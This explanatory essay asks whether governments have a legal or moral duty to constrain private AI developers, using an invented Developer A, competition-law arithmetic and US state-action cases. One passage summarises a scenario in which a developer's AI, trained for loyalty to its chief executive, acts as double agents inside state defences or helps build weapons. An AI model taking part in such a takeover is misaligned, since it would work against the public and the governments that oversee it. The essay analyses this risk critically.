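# Government duties to constrain the power of private AI developers

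## What it means to say a government must act against private power

Private AI developers build large AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated decisions, and sell access to them. A few of these companies now decide who may use the most capable models, at what price and for which purposes. Governments have many legal tools for limiting this power, but it is less settled whether they have any obligation to use them. That question involves constitutional law, human rights treaties, competition law and public utility regulation, which imposes duties such as fair access and fair prices on private providers of basic services.

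Lawyers call a government's obligation to act an affirmative duty, as opposed to a negative duty not to interfere with a right. A ban on state censorship creates a negative duty, which officials meet by leaving speakers alone. Someone who argues that government must stop a private company from silencing speakers is asserting a kind of affirmative duty called a duty to protect, which requires a state to shield people's rights from harm by private parties.

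### The AI stack and Developer A

AI services are built on layers known together as the AI stack. From the bottom up, these are specialised chips, cloud computing (data centres whose capacity other firms rent), the models, and the applications and the channels through which they reach users. The political scientist Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that leading developers have centralised control in three ways: the same company builds the model, holds the computing infrastructure beneath it and rewrites the rules of access at will. The point about infrastructure looks too broad, because by Stanger's own account one leading developer has committed to spend $250 billion with a single cloud provider. A company with great power over its users may therefore depend on a firm one layer down.

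The argument about access is stronger. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible choice but objects that one private firm made it alone, without public deliberation or accountability to anyone.

An invented case makes the legal questions easier to follow. Developer A sells 45% of all paid access to AI models in a certain country. It keeps its strongest model in-house, where no customer can buy the use of it. It also supplies the model that the country's benefits agency uses in deciding claims. Three parties complain to the government:

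- a newspaper, because Developer A has cut it off from the service;
- a rival company, because Developer A refuses it access to the in-house model;
- a claimant, because the agency denied her benefits on the model's advice.

A 45% market share is large and would by itself add 2,025 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. But it doesn't show whether the newspaper could switch to another supplier the next morning.

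The claimant's position differs from the other two because a public agency made the decision that hurt her. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) identifies access to benefits as one of the areas where AI systems strain legal doctrines that presuppose a human decision-maker. It also proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. That proposal changes little for a claim that the government has a duty to act, because a government acting on any of the three complaints will still have to give its orders to Developer A or to its own agency, which are the bodies that can obey them.

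### May, ought and must

The sentence "government should rein in Developer A" can mean three different things. The first is that government may act, meaning that a constitution or statute gives some public body the authority to regulate. Lawyers call that authority a power, but it is quite different from the power Developer A has over its customers. The second is that government ought to act, which is a claim of policy or morality. The third and strongest is that government must act, so a public body that does nothing breaks the law.

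The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed terms that distinguish these claims. In his scheme, if one person has a right, someone else owes a duty. If one person has a power, someone else has a liability, meaning that the holder of the power can change their legal position. Suppose the competition agency has the power to order Developer A to open its in-house model. Developer A then has a liability, because the agency may issue the order. The rival company does not yet have a right to the order. It would need to show that the agency owes it a duty to issue one, and a statute under which the agency "may" act does not establish that duty.

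Writers can just as easily slip from saying that a government ought to act to saying that it must. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, discusses Anthropic's refusal to drop terms barring the US Department of Defense from using its model for mass domestic surveillance or to power autonomous lethal weapons. Gantt agrees with both limits but objects that a company set them. He argues that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the terms, that courts would be reluctant to enforce them against a president, and that while they stand, legislators feel less pressure to write a law. He writes that in a democratic republic the people and their elected representatives "must" draw such lines. This is a strong argument about who ought to decide, but Gantt cites no constitutional clause or statute that obliges Congress to legislate.

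Opponents of regulation make the same kind of mistake in reverse. Proving that no legal duty exists does not show that government lacks the power to act or that inaction is wise. And if a constitution does contain a duty, evidence that compliance will be expensive is relevant to how government should comply but does not cancel the duty.

### What a claim of duty has to specify

A complete claim that a government must act against private power has six elements: who owes the duty, to whom, from what legal source, what triggers it, what it requires, and who can enforce it. Leaving one out usually hides the claim's weak point. Government consists of several bodies, for instance, and a court that would readily order an agency to decide a pending case may refuse to order a parliament to pass a law. A duty to the public at large may give an injured party, such as a newspaper, no legal claim of its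 own. The trigger could be harm that has already happened, a foreseeable risk of harm, or the mere existence of unchecked power, and these can arise years apart.

The table sets out one plausible version of each complaint. All three are claims for testing, and any of them may fail.

| Element | Newspaper | Rival company | Benefits claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The legislature | The competition agency | The benefits agency |
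| To whom | The newspaper, perhaps also its readers | The public, perhaps also the rival | The claimant |
| Source | A constitutional or treaty right to free expression | A competition statute | A right to fair procedure, or the agency's own statute |
| Trigger | A private cut-off from a service that public debate depends on | Market power, and a refusal that harms competition | A denial that rests on the model's advice |
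| What it requires | A law with rules on access and a route of appeal | An investigation, or an order to grant access | Reasons, and a fresh decision by an official |
| Who can enforce it | A constitutional or human rights court | A court that reviews agency inaction | A tribunal or ordinary court |

Market power here means a firm's ability to raise prices, cut quality or exclude rivals without losing the business it would lose if it faced competition. The newspaper's claim is the hardest to complete because it would require the most from the body that courts are least willing to command, and because it rests on a right that in many countries binds only the state. Under the state-action doctrine in the United States, most constitutional rights bind only government and those whom courts treat as government.

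### Duties that no court will enforce

A duty is justiciable if it is suitable for a court to decide. Some constitutions impose duties that they expressly make non-justiciable. Article 37 of India's constitution makes it "the duty of the State" to follow a set of principles of state policy when it legislates, but bars courts from enforcing them.

Ireland has a similar arrangement. Article 45 of its constitution, unchanged since 1937, leaves it to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, to apply the article's principles when making laws, and forbids the courts to rule on them. One principle comes close to the subject of private power over AI: the state shall direct its policy towards preventing free competition from concentrating ownership or control of "essential commodities" in a few individuals, to the detriment of everyone else. According to the legal guide *Economic Rights*, courts cannot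 strike down a law for offending these principles, but may consider them when interpreting the constitution.

If Developer A's country had such a clause, the rival could tell members of parliament that advanced AI models have become an essential commodity and that parliament is neglecting its constitutional duty, but it could not sue on the clause. How much this argument would help depends on whether legislators care about the duty. Kenny and McCann (2022), in *Directive Principles, Political Constitutionalism, and Constitutional Culture*, describe Ireland's principles as "failed". Ireland's experience does not prove that political duties never work, but anyone who relies on one should be able to say what will make politicians honour it. Even so, under the Indian text legislators are plainly not free to ignore a duty just because no court will enforce it.

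### The moral case for a duty

Legal sources for a duty to protect are patchy, and much of the push to recognise one comes from moral philosophy. Henry Shue (1996), in *Correlative Duties*, a chapter of *Basic Rights*, argues that a state cannot honour any right by restraint alone. A state has to spend money and effort to secure even freedom from torture, which looks like a purely negative right. *Legal Duties*, by the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), makes the same point about free speech, which is worth little without a working court system. Shue concludes that every basic right carries three duties, which are to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have lost it. Human rights lawyers now usually speak of duties to respect, protect and fulfil.

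Shue's main illustration is about private economic power. In an isolated village, one farmer grows a quarter of the beans in the local market and is the only person who hires labourers. A company offers him a good price to grow flowers for export, along with labour-saving machinery. He accepts, and the price of beans soars, labourers lose income, and the poorest families can no longer buy enough food. Neither the farmer nor the company meant any harm, and it is hard to say that either violated anyone's rights. Still, their deal caused the hunger, and someone should have had the job of preventing it.

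The parallel with Developer A holds only in part. Shue's argument covers basic rights, with subsistence as his central example, so it applies well to the claimant who has lost her benefits. Extending it to the newspaper requires a further argument that access to a particular company's model is now part of free expression. The rival's interest in the in-house model is commercial, so any duty there would have to rest on what the public loses. The village case also leaves the remedy open, since a government could restrict the contract, tax it or hand out food. Even when a duty to protect is certain, what it requires may be unclear, which is one reason courts hesitate over it.

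Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from freedom instead of need. On his account, one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in that person's choices more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses it. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. By this reasoning, the newspaper in the invented case had a grievance even before Developer A cut it off, if it could already publish only as long as Developer A allowed it.

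Pettit is concerned only with power over the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society. He holds that people are secure enough in these choices when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He lists relations between corporations and consumers among those where domination can arise. Goodwill does not end domination, so the remedy has to be law. People may direct their complaint to the state that left the law inadequate, even when no one deserves blame for the situation, which gives the state something close to a moral duty to protect them.

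Pettit also distinguishes domination, in which an existing agent can interfere with you now, from the risk that some agent will acquire that ability later. That risk matters in proportion to its probability. Pettit's argument therefore applies in full if Developer A can silence the newspaper today, but if the worry is what the company might do with its in-house model in three years, the case for acting depends on a forecast.

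The same theory also gives reasons to be wary of the state. A government strong enough to discipline Developer A is strong enough to dominate its citizens, and Pettit notes that republican thinkers have worried about despots more often than about private masters. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, thinks this difficulty is fatal, because citizens who are powerful enough to resist their government are also powerful enough, together, to dominate any individual among them. Pettit replies, using the distinction above, that the possibility of people banding together against you does not mean that a group with the power to do so exists. This answers the objection about hypothetical coalitions, but it does not resolve the worry about a regulator, which exists and has a will of its own. A Pettit-style duty to constrain developers therefore has to come with constraints on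 whoever carries it out.

### The view that a constitution only restrains the state

Many lawyers, especially in the United States, deny that these arguments establish a constitutional duty. Barber, who criticizes their position in *Fallacies of Negative Constitutionalism*, says they see the constitution as a set of institutions for turning popular preferences into law, within limits that rights impose. On that view, voters may choose whether to demand that government constrain Developer A. By contrast, a citizen who holds a positive right, meaning a right to government action, can compel the government to act, as McNaughton (2001) explains in *Positive Rights in Constitutional Law*. The US Supreme Court refused to recognize such a right in *DeShaney*, a case about a child whom social workers failed to remove from a violent father. It declared that the Constitution's due process clause places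 no affirmative obligations on state governments.

The reasons behind this view deserve weight. When a court orders the government to protect one person, it commits money and attention that elected officials might have spent on another. Protecting one person also usually means coercing someone else. An order to readmit the newspaper limits what Developer A may do with its own service, and the company has rights too. Shue replies that even negative rights cost money, which answers the objection about expense better than the objection about who should set priorities. But the restraint-only view does not fully describe even the US Constitution, whose guarantee of jury trial obliges the government to provide a jury.

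Under the negative view, the newspaper and the rival lose their constitutional argument for protection, though a statute might still help them. The claimant loses much less, because she can argue that the state itself took away her benefits, and a constitution that only restrains the state may still apply to that.

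## Establishing how much power a developer holds

Anyone who says that a government must act against Developer A must first show what kind of power the company has. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power between states and AI firms as the ability of either to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. Almost any large company meets that definition. Arguments about AI developers usually rely on narrower kinds of power: market power, control of infrastructure that others depend on, influence over information, or possession of capabilities that the state lacks. A company can have one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

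A large share of sales suggests market power, but how customers respond when the service gets worse or more expensive is better evidence. If Developer A has 45% of sales and keeps nearly all its customers after raising prices by 10%, it probably has market power, but if a third of them leave within a month, its share of sales overstated that power.

An investigator can assess a developer's control of infrastructure by mapping who depends on whom and estimating how long a replacement would take. The investigator would ask the benefits agency how soon it could start using another supplier's model, and whether it could keep deciding claims in the meantime. Sales figures are a poor guide to this kind of dependence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites OECD work which found that overall market shares can understate dependence on a particular input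 that is hard to substitute.

Influence over information is harder to prove, because a large audience is not sufficient evidence. There must also be evidence that the company's choices change the answers people receive, and that those answers change what people believe or do. The first can be tested, for instance, by putting the same questions to successive versions of the model. The second requires an experiment with a comparison group. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that concentration may give a few companies outsized influence over the information people see. Their prediction is based on the structure of the industry and would not by itself prove that Developer A has such influence.

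Showing that a company has capabilities the state lacks requires a demonstration that outsiders can check, and then a comparison with the state's own capabilities. Governments often keep these secret, so the comparison may be impossible to complete.

### Working out the index

Competition agencies usually start with market shares. Suppose the other four sellers in Developer A's country hold 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The HHI is then:

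45² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,025 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,000

The scale runs from near zero, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000, for a single seller. Squaring each firm's market share gives large firms extra weight, so Developer A accounts for about two thirds of the total with less than half of the sales.

If Developer A buys the smallest firm, its share becomes 50% and the index rises to 3,450. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² replaces a² + b². The increase here is 2 × 45 × 5 = 450.

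The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, classifies a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. Developer A's purchase meets both tests, though the companies could still try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

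These are the 2023 guidelines, which remain in force in late 2026. Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson told his staff in February 2025 that guidelines become largely worthless if they change with every administration. Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a guide to merger law published in July, confirms that both federal agencies kept the guidelines but left open the possibility of revising them later. The 2010 guidelines set the thresholds at 2,500 and a rise of 200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024). Developer A's purchase exceeds those figures too. If it instead bought a firm with 2% of the market, the rise would be 180, which is enough for the presumption under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 ones.

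These rules apply only to mergers. If Developer A reached a 45% market share by building a better product, without buying another company, no presumption arises. Merger control could stop it from growing by acquisition but would not reduce its existing share.

### Redrawing the market

The calculation also depends on an agreed definition of the market. Developer A's 45% is a share of paid access to AI models. Many organisations instead use their own computers to run open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. If counting this use doubled the size of the market, and fifty suppliers each accounted for 1% of the new total, every original seller's share would halve.

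An agency could also narrow the market to models strong enough for the most demanding work. Suppose only Developer A and the firm with a 25% share sell such models. The table shows the result of the same purchase in each market.

| Market | Developer A's share before | HHI before | HHI after | Rise | Presumption against the merger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid access to models | 45% | 3,000 | 3,450 | 450 | Yes |
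| Paid access plus open-weight models that users run themselves | 22.5% | 800 | 912.5 | 112.5 | No |
| Only the strongest models | 64.3% | 5,408 | 5,408 | 0 | No |

Developer A looks like an ordinary large firm in the wide market and a dominant one in the narrow market. But in the narrow market, the purchase raises no presumption against the merger, because the firm Developer A is buying doesn't compete there. Proving Developer A's power and blocking the merger may therefore require different market definitions, and anyone who tries to do both should expect the company's lawyers to point out the inconsistency.

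No definition in the table accounts for a shared supplier. If all five sellers rent their computing from one cloud company, the index for model access is still 3,000. Marciniak therefore argues that investigators should look at the whole network of dependencies connecting chips, cloud contracts, developer tools, data and access to users.

### The evidence at each layer

Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the AI stack, in chips. Marciniak describes several stages of chip production with hardly any alternative suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is uniquely important for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms supplies the fast memory those chips need. Nvidia designs the leading AI processors and owns the software that many developers use to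 program them.

Nvidia's results give some idea of what its market position is worth. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. The company kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Margins that high are better evidence of market power than revenue is, although a temporary shortage can also produce them.

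In cloud computing, Narechania and Sitaraman found in 2024 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the market. Capital spending suggests how hard it would be to join them. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that, for 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of as much as $740 billion. Few newcomers could raise comparable sums, but the figures are ambiguous evidence of power, because firms also spend heavily when they fear losing to each other.

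The evidence at the model layer is more mixed. Developers do control access to their best models. Anthropic restricted one to vetted partners in April. In September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and at first limited its strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Narechania and Sitaraman explain that developers can do this because customers reach a proprietary model only through its application programming interface (API), a connection that the developer runs and can close, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has their own copy.

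But no developer held the lead for long in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely used index on 28 October, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). By 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best open-weight models are months behind the leaders. A newspaper that lost access to Developer A's models could switch to a rival of similar quality, or to an open-weight model that is somewhat behind but that nobody could withdraw.

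Narechania and Sitaraman consider open models an imperfect substitute for other competition because of how the industry is organised. The newspaper would still need chips or a cloud provider to run one. That seems right, but it is evidence that the chip and cloud companies hold power, and only weak evidence that a developer renting computing from them does.

### When concentration endangers rights

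Even strong proof of concentration leaves open whether anyone's rights are at risk. Marciniak, whose subject is human rights in the European Union, says plainly that concentration is not in itself a violation, since large firms can also provide reliable services and make sophisticated tools widely available. The risk is greatest, on this account, when four conditions coincide:

- people need the service to take part in economic or social life;
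- the provider is hard to replace;
- the provider makes its decisions opaquely;
- nobody affected can obtain an effective review.

The newspaper can probably satisfy the last two conditions if Developer A gave no reasons and offers no appeal. It will have more trouble showing that Developer A is hard to replace, since four other companies sell access. Its case would be stronger if it could show that its archive, software and staff routines depend so heavily on Developer A's system that switching would take a year.

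The claimant has a stronger case on need and on replacement, because she cannot take her claim to a different benefits agency. Her case may be weaker on review, because if a tribunal can examine the model's advice and overturn the denial, she already has much of what Marciniak thinks is missing in the dangerous cases. The rival company fits the conditions badly because it wants access to a model that no outsider uses. It would have to argue that taking part in economic life now requires a product that isn't on sale.

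Marciniak derives the conditions from a narrative review of research and legal materials, and doesn't test them against cases where only two or three were present. The conditions also set no threshold for how hard replacement must be. They work well as a list of things to prove, but a court would find them too loose to decide a case. Their main advantage over the HHI is their focus on what happens to the people affected.

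### Capability that no market share records

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks on cryptographic methods that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

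Anthropic (2026) disclosed more serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to those standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

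The government's part in the episode is disputed. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and communications security, had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports a request from the administration for a pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. The NSA has since pushed back on such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

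The models were unreleased, so they had no market share, and the HHI for model access was the same after the discoveries as before. Developer A's in-house model also has no market share. If it could do something comparable, sales data would not reveal this to the competition agency, and the government might depend on the company to volunteer the information.

It is less certain how far the episode proves that the companies had a capability the state lacked. Outsiders can check some findings easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by an independent cryptographer, explains that the finder can send others the code to try for an attack like the one on HAWK, which runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is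 the one that matters. The December methods are unpublished, so the public has to rely on the companies' word and the government's behaviour, which is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses are real.

The comparison with the state is the weaker half of the proof. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and had advanced much faster than expected. VandeHei also notes that much of the world's most advanced code-breaking takes place inside NSA headquarters, with highly classified tools. The agency may have known of some of these weaknesses already. VandeHei reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The episode supports the claim that private companies made discoveries of national importance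 on their own initiative and that the state's response depended heavily on their cooperation, but not that the state was helpless.

### Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) argues that power of this kind could grow very quickly. As of June 2026, the top companies were within a few months of each other. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company that advances one unit a month and leads by three months is three units ahead. If AI makes research ten times faster, a three-month lead puts the company thirty units ahead.

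Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a slight lead when AI systems match human researchers would soon have vastly more powerful AI than anyone else. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI for defense against AI, including the company's own. If the company had trained the system to be loyal to its chief executive, the state would be relying on something like a network of double agents. The company could instead keep the system in-house and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

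The argument depends on a company being ahead at the right moment. The lead in released models changed more than once in autumn 2026, which counts against picking any one company as the likely winner, but a developer could have a much longer private lead. The cryptography findings give a rare look at unreleased models. Two companies reached similar results separately, so neither seems to have been far ahead, at least in that field. This doesn't refute Cotra, who argues that even a short lead could be enough.

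It also needs research to accelerate sharply, and Cotra herself says the outcome depends heavily on how fast this happens. Surprising progress in cryptography shows that AI can speed up difficult mathematical work, but AI research also requires experiments that use chips, electricity and time. If those become the bottleneck, a tenfold increase in research ideas might produce far less than a tenfold increase in progress, and competitors would have months to catch up.

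The least certain step in the argument is that superior AI would give a developer power over a state. Companies have held state-like power before. Singh and Reuel give the example of the British East India Company, which by the nineteenth century had a private army and collected taxes. But they also list ways states can weaken AI firms, such as cutting off electricity, restricting access to chips and requiring outside safety checks before development continues. A government that used these powers early could probably stop a company from turning a research lead into weapons, but they might be useless if it waited until its own forces depended on the company's AI.

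Cotra's preferred remedies include making developers sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. Keeping several companies level might also prevent domination, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe. One reader, Linch, replied that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies partly or fully, which would also concentrate power.

This mainly affects the timing of any duty to act. Cotra's scenario is too uncertain to prove that Developer A has decisive power today, but it is a good reason for a government to find out what the in-house model can do and how much it is speeding up the company's research. Neither would be clear from sales figures before the company's lead became hard to reverse.

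## Testing whether the constitution binds the developer directly

Each complaint would be simpler if Developer A counted as part of the government. The constitution's negative duties would then apply to the company, and the complainants would not have to prove that the state has an affirmative duty to protect them. The newspaper could assert its free speech rights against Developer A, and the benefits claimant could demand notice and a hearing from it. Whether Developer A counts as part of the government is therefore the first question to resolve, before any search for an affirmative duty.

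Suppose Developer A operates in the United States and the benefits agency is a state agency. Under the state-action doctrine, most constitutional claims against the company require proof that it is a state actor, meaning a private party whose conduct a court treats as the government's own. People usually bring such claims under section 1983, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1871 and allows suits against those who violate constitutional rights while using state authority.

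The doctrine follows the Constitution's wording. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth lists things that "no State shall" do. BeVier and Harrison (2010) observe that the document consists overwhelmingly of rules about government. *State Action Doctrine* notes one exception, the Thirteenth Amendment, which outlaws slavery no matter who practises it.

### How the doctrine narrowed

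The rule dates from the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that punished private racial discrimination. A casebook from the legal education publisher CALI explains that the Court read the Fourteenth Amendment as covering aggression by states but not the wrongful acts of individuals.

Courts have had trouble separating the two ever since, because state law backs nearly everything private parties do. Contract and property law, for example, back Developer A's refusal to serve the newspaper. If that backing were enough, almost every private refusal would be state action. Lakier, in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, traces how the Court's answer changed. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the Court readily found state action. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), a restaurant that rented space in a publicly owned parking garage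 refused to serve Black customers, and the Court held the state responsible because it had put its property and prestige behind the discrimination.

In the 1970s the Court began to require a close connection between the state and the particular act in dispute. By Lakier's count, the Court found state action by someone other than a government official or employee no more than half a dozen times between 1970 and 2019. Anyone who relies on the older cases has to explain why they still help.

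### Public functions and the electricity company

A private party can be a state actor if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the classic example, a shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, including its streets. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a sidewalk against the company's wishes, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that a company running a town open to the public could not suppress speech there the way a homeowner could at home.

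The newspaper might argue that Developer A owns the modern equivalent of those streets, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974) makes that argument very difficult. Metropolitan Edison was a private utility that supplied electricity to York, Pennsylvania, under a certificate from the state's utility commission. In 1970 it closed Catherine Jackson's account over unpaid bills, then supplied her home through another occupant's account. He left in August 1971 and nobody paid after that, though Jackson said that no bills came. In October an employee told her that someone had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked for an account in the name of her son, who was 12. Four days later the company cut off the power without further notice.

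Jackson sued for damages and for an order to keep the electricity on until she had received notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. She lost by six votes to three. The edited opinions in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*, show Justice Rehnquist rejecting her arguments one at a time:

- Monopoly: Even if Pennsylvania had given the company a monopoly, that had too little to do with the decision to disconnect her.
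- Essential service: State law required the utility to supply electricity but placed no such obligation on the state. The case would have been different if the company had been using a sovereign power, such as the power to take land.
- Public interest: If serving the public interest made a business a state actor, the rule would also catch doctors, lawyers and a grocer selling milk.
- Official approval: The company's filed terms allowed it to disconnect customers who didn't pay. The commission had let those terms stand but had not ordered the practice.

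Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the majority had dismissed each factor separately when it should have weighed them together. Justice Marshall thought that the usual reason for not applying the Constitution to private firms, the value of pluralism and diversity, was irrelevant when there was only one electric company in town. He also warned that under the majority's reasoning a utility could refuse to serve Black customers without violating the Constitution. Statutes can forbid that, but Marshall was right that the majority's test did not prevent it.

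Developer A's links to the state are weaker than Metropolitan Edison's on almost every point. It has 45% of sales and four competitors, holds no certificate from a regulator and writes its own terms of service. Even strong proof of market power will not make it a state actor. Turning it into a public utility would not either, because Metropolitan Edison was a public utility and was still not a state actor.

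### Hosting other people's speech

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) made the newspaper's position harder still. New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels that the public can use for free, first come, first served. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit, MNN, to run these channels in Manhattan. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film about MNN's alleged neglect of East Harlem. MNN broadcast the film, received complaints and, after a further dispute, suspended both producers from all its services. They sued under the First Amendment.

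The Court ruled for MNN, five to four. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that running public access channels was not a traditional and exclusive government function. *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors* (Goldman, 2019) reproduces the passage in which Kavanaugh points out that grocery stores put up community bulletin boards and comedy clubs hold open mic nights. Justia's summary of the ruling, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, adds that the city's choice of MNN was comparable to a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which is enough by itself to make a private entity a state actor. The four dissenters thought that MNN had "stepped into the City's shoes" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter).

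Lakier makes two good criticisms of the majority. Kavanaugh wanted to protect private owners' freedom to choose what appears in their forums, but New York law gave the owners of these channels no such freedom. The exclusivity requirement also fits poorly with the cases meant to illustrate it, since thousands of American towns were privately owned in the early twentieth century.

But even if the dissenters had won, the newspaper would gain little. Their argument depended on the city having given MNN a public responsibility, and no public body has asked Developer A to provide a forum. *Lights Camera State Action* concludes that *Halleck* largely closed off First Amendment claims against platforms such as Twitter. A developer that sells access to a model looks even less like the operator of a public forum, because most of what its customers do with the model is not public speech.

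### Decisions that the state compels

A private decision can also count as the state's if officials forced it. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), concerned New York nursing home patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. They objected that homes could discharge them or transfer them to cheaper facilities without notice or a hearing. The state licensed and subsidised the homes, and paid the medical expenses of more than 90% of the patients. It also required doctors to fill in a form that gave each patient a numerical score.

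The Court still found no state action. It held that a state is ordinarily responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave such significant encouragement that the choice must count as the state's own. Approval or acquiescence is not enough. A doctor could admit a patient despite a low score, so "the physicians, and not the forms," made the decision. The majority accused the dissenters of treating the form as a mechanical exercise, when several of its questions called for medical judgment.

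Under this test, the newspaper would have a much better claim if it found evidence that officials had threatened to take public contracts away from Developer A unless it dropped a customer critical of the government. The officials would then have breached their own negative duty not to suppress speech. Without such evidence, a government that knew about the cut-off and did nothing has only acquiesced in it.

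### Acting with officials, or run by them

Joint action does not require the state to compel the private party's conduct, but officials must still take part. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same day as *Blum*, a Virginia truck-stop operator owed money to his supplier. The supplier told a court, without the operator present, that it believed he might dispose of his property to avoid paying. A clerk issued a writ, and the county sheriff enforced it, tying up the property before any hearing. The Court held that the supplier had acted jointly with state officers and that its conduct was fairly attributable to the state. The operator could therefore challenge the seizure procedure under the Constitution, but a claim that the supplier had merely misused the procedure would not have been enough.

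The Court found state action on a different basis in *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001). A private association that regulated school sports had penalised an academy for using "undue influence" to recruit football players. Duncan (2023) notes that all the association's voting members at the time were public school administrators. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the association was a state actor. Justice Souter explained that the "pervasive entwinement" of public institutions and officials in its workings outweighed its nominally private character (Walsh, 2001).

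By contrast, Developer A's owners and managers are private. Partial nationalisation, which one of Cotra's readers expects for AI companies, could change that. Even then, a complainant would have to show that the company had violated a constitutional right. Brentwood Academy won on the state-action question in 2001 but lost the case in 2007, when the Supreme Court found that enforcing the recruiting rule had not violated the school's free-speech rights.

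### Vendors that supply the reasoning for public decisions

Only the benefits claimant can claim that Developer A played a part in a public decision. Crawford and Schultz (2019) argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* that courts should hold some AI vendors directly responsible for constitutional violations in such cases.

One of their examples is Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who needed help with many daily tasks. A nurse had assessed her as needing 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 an assessor asked much the same questions but entered the answers into a computer, and an algorithm cut her care to 32 hours. Neither the assessor nor the state could explain why. Affected people sued in Arkansas and Idaho and won, largely because the states had failed to give proper notice and explanation. But they sued only the agencies, which knew little about how the systems worked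 and couldn't easily correct them.

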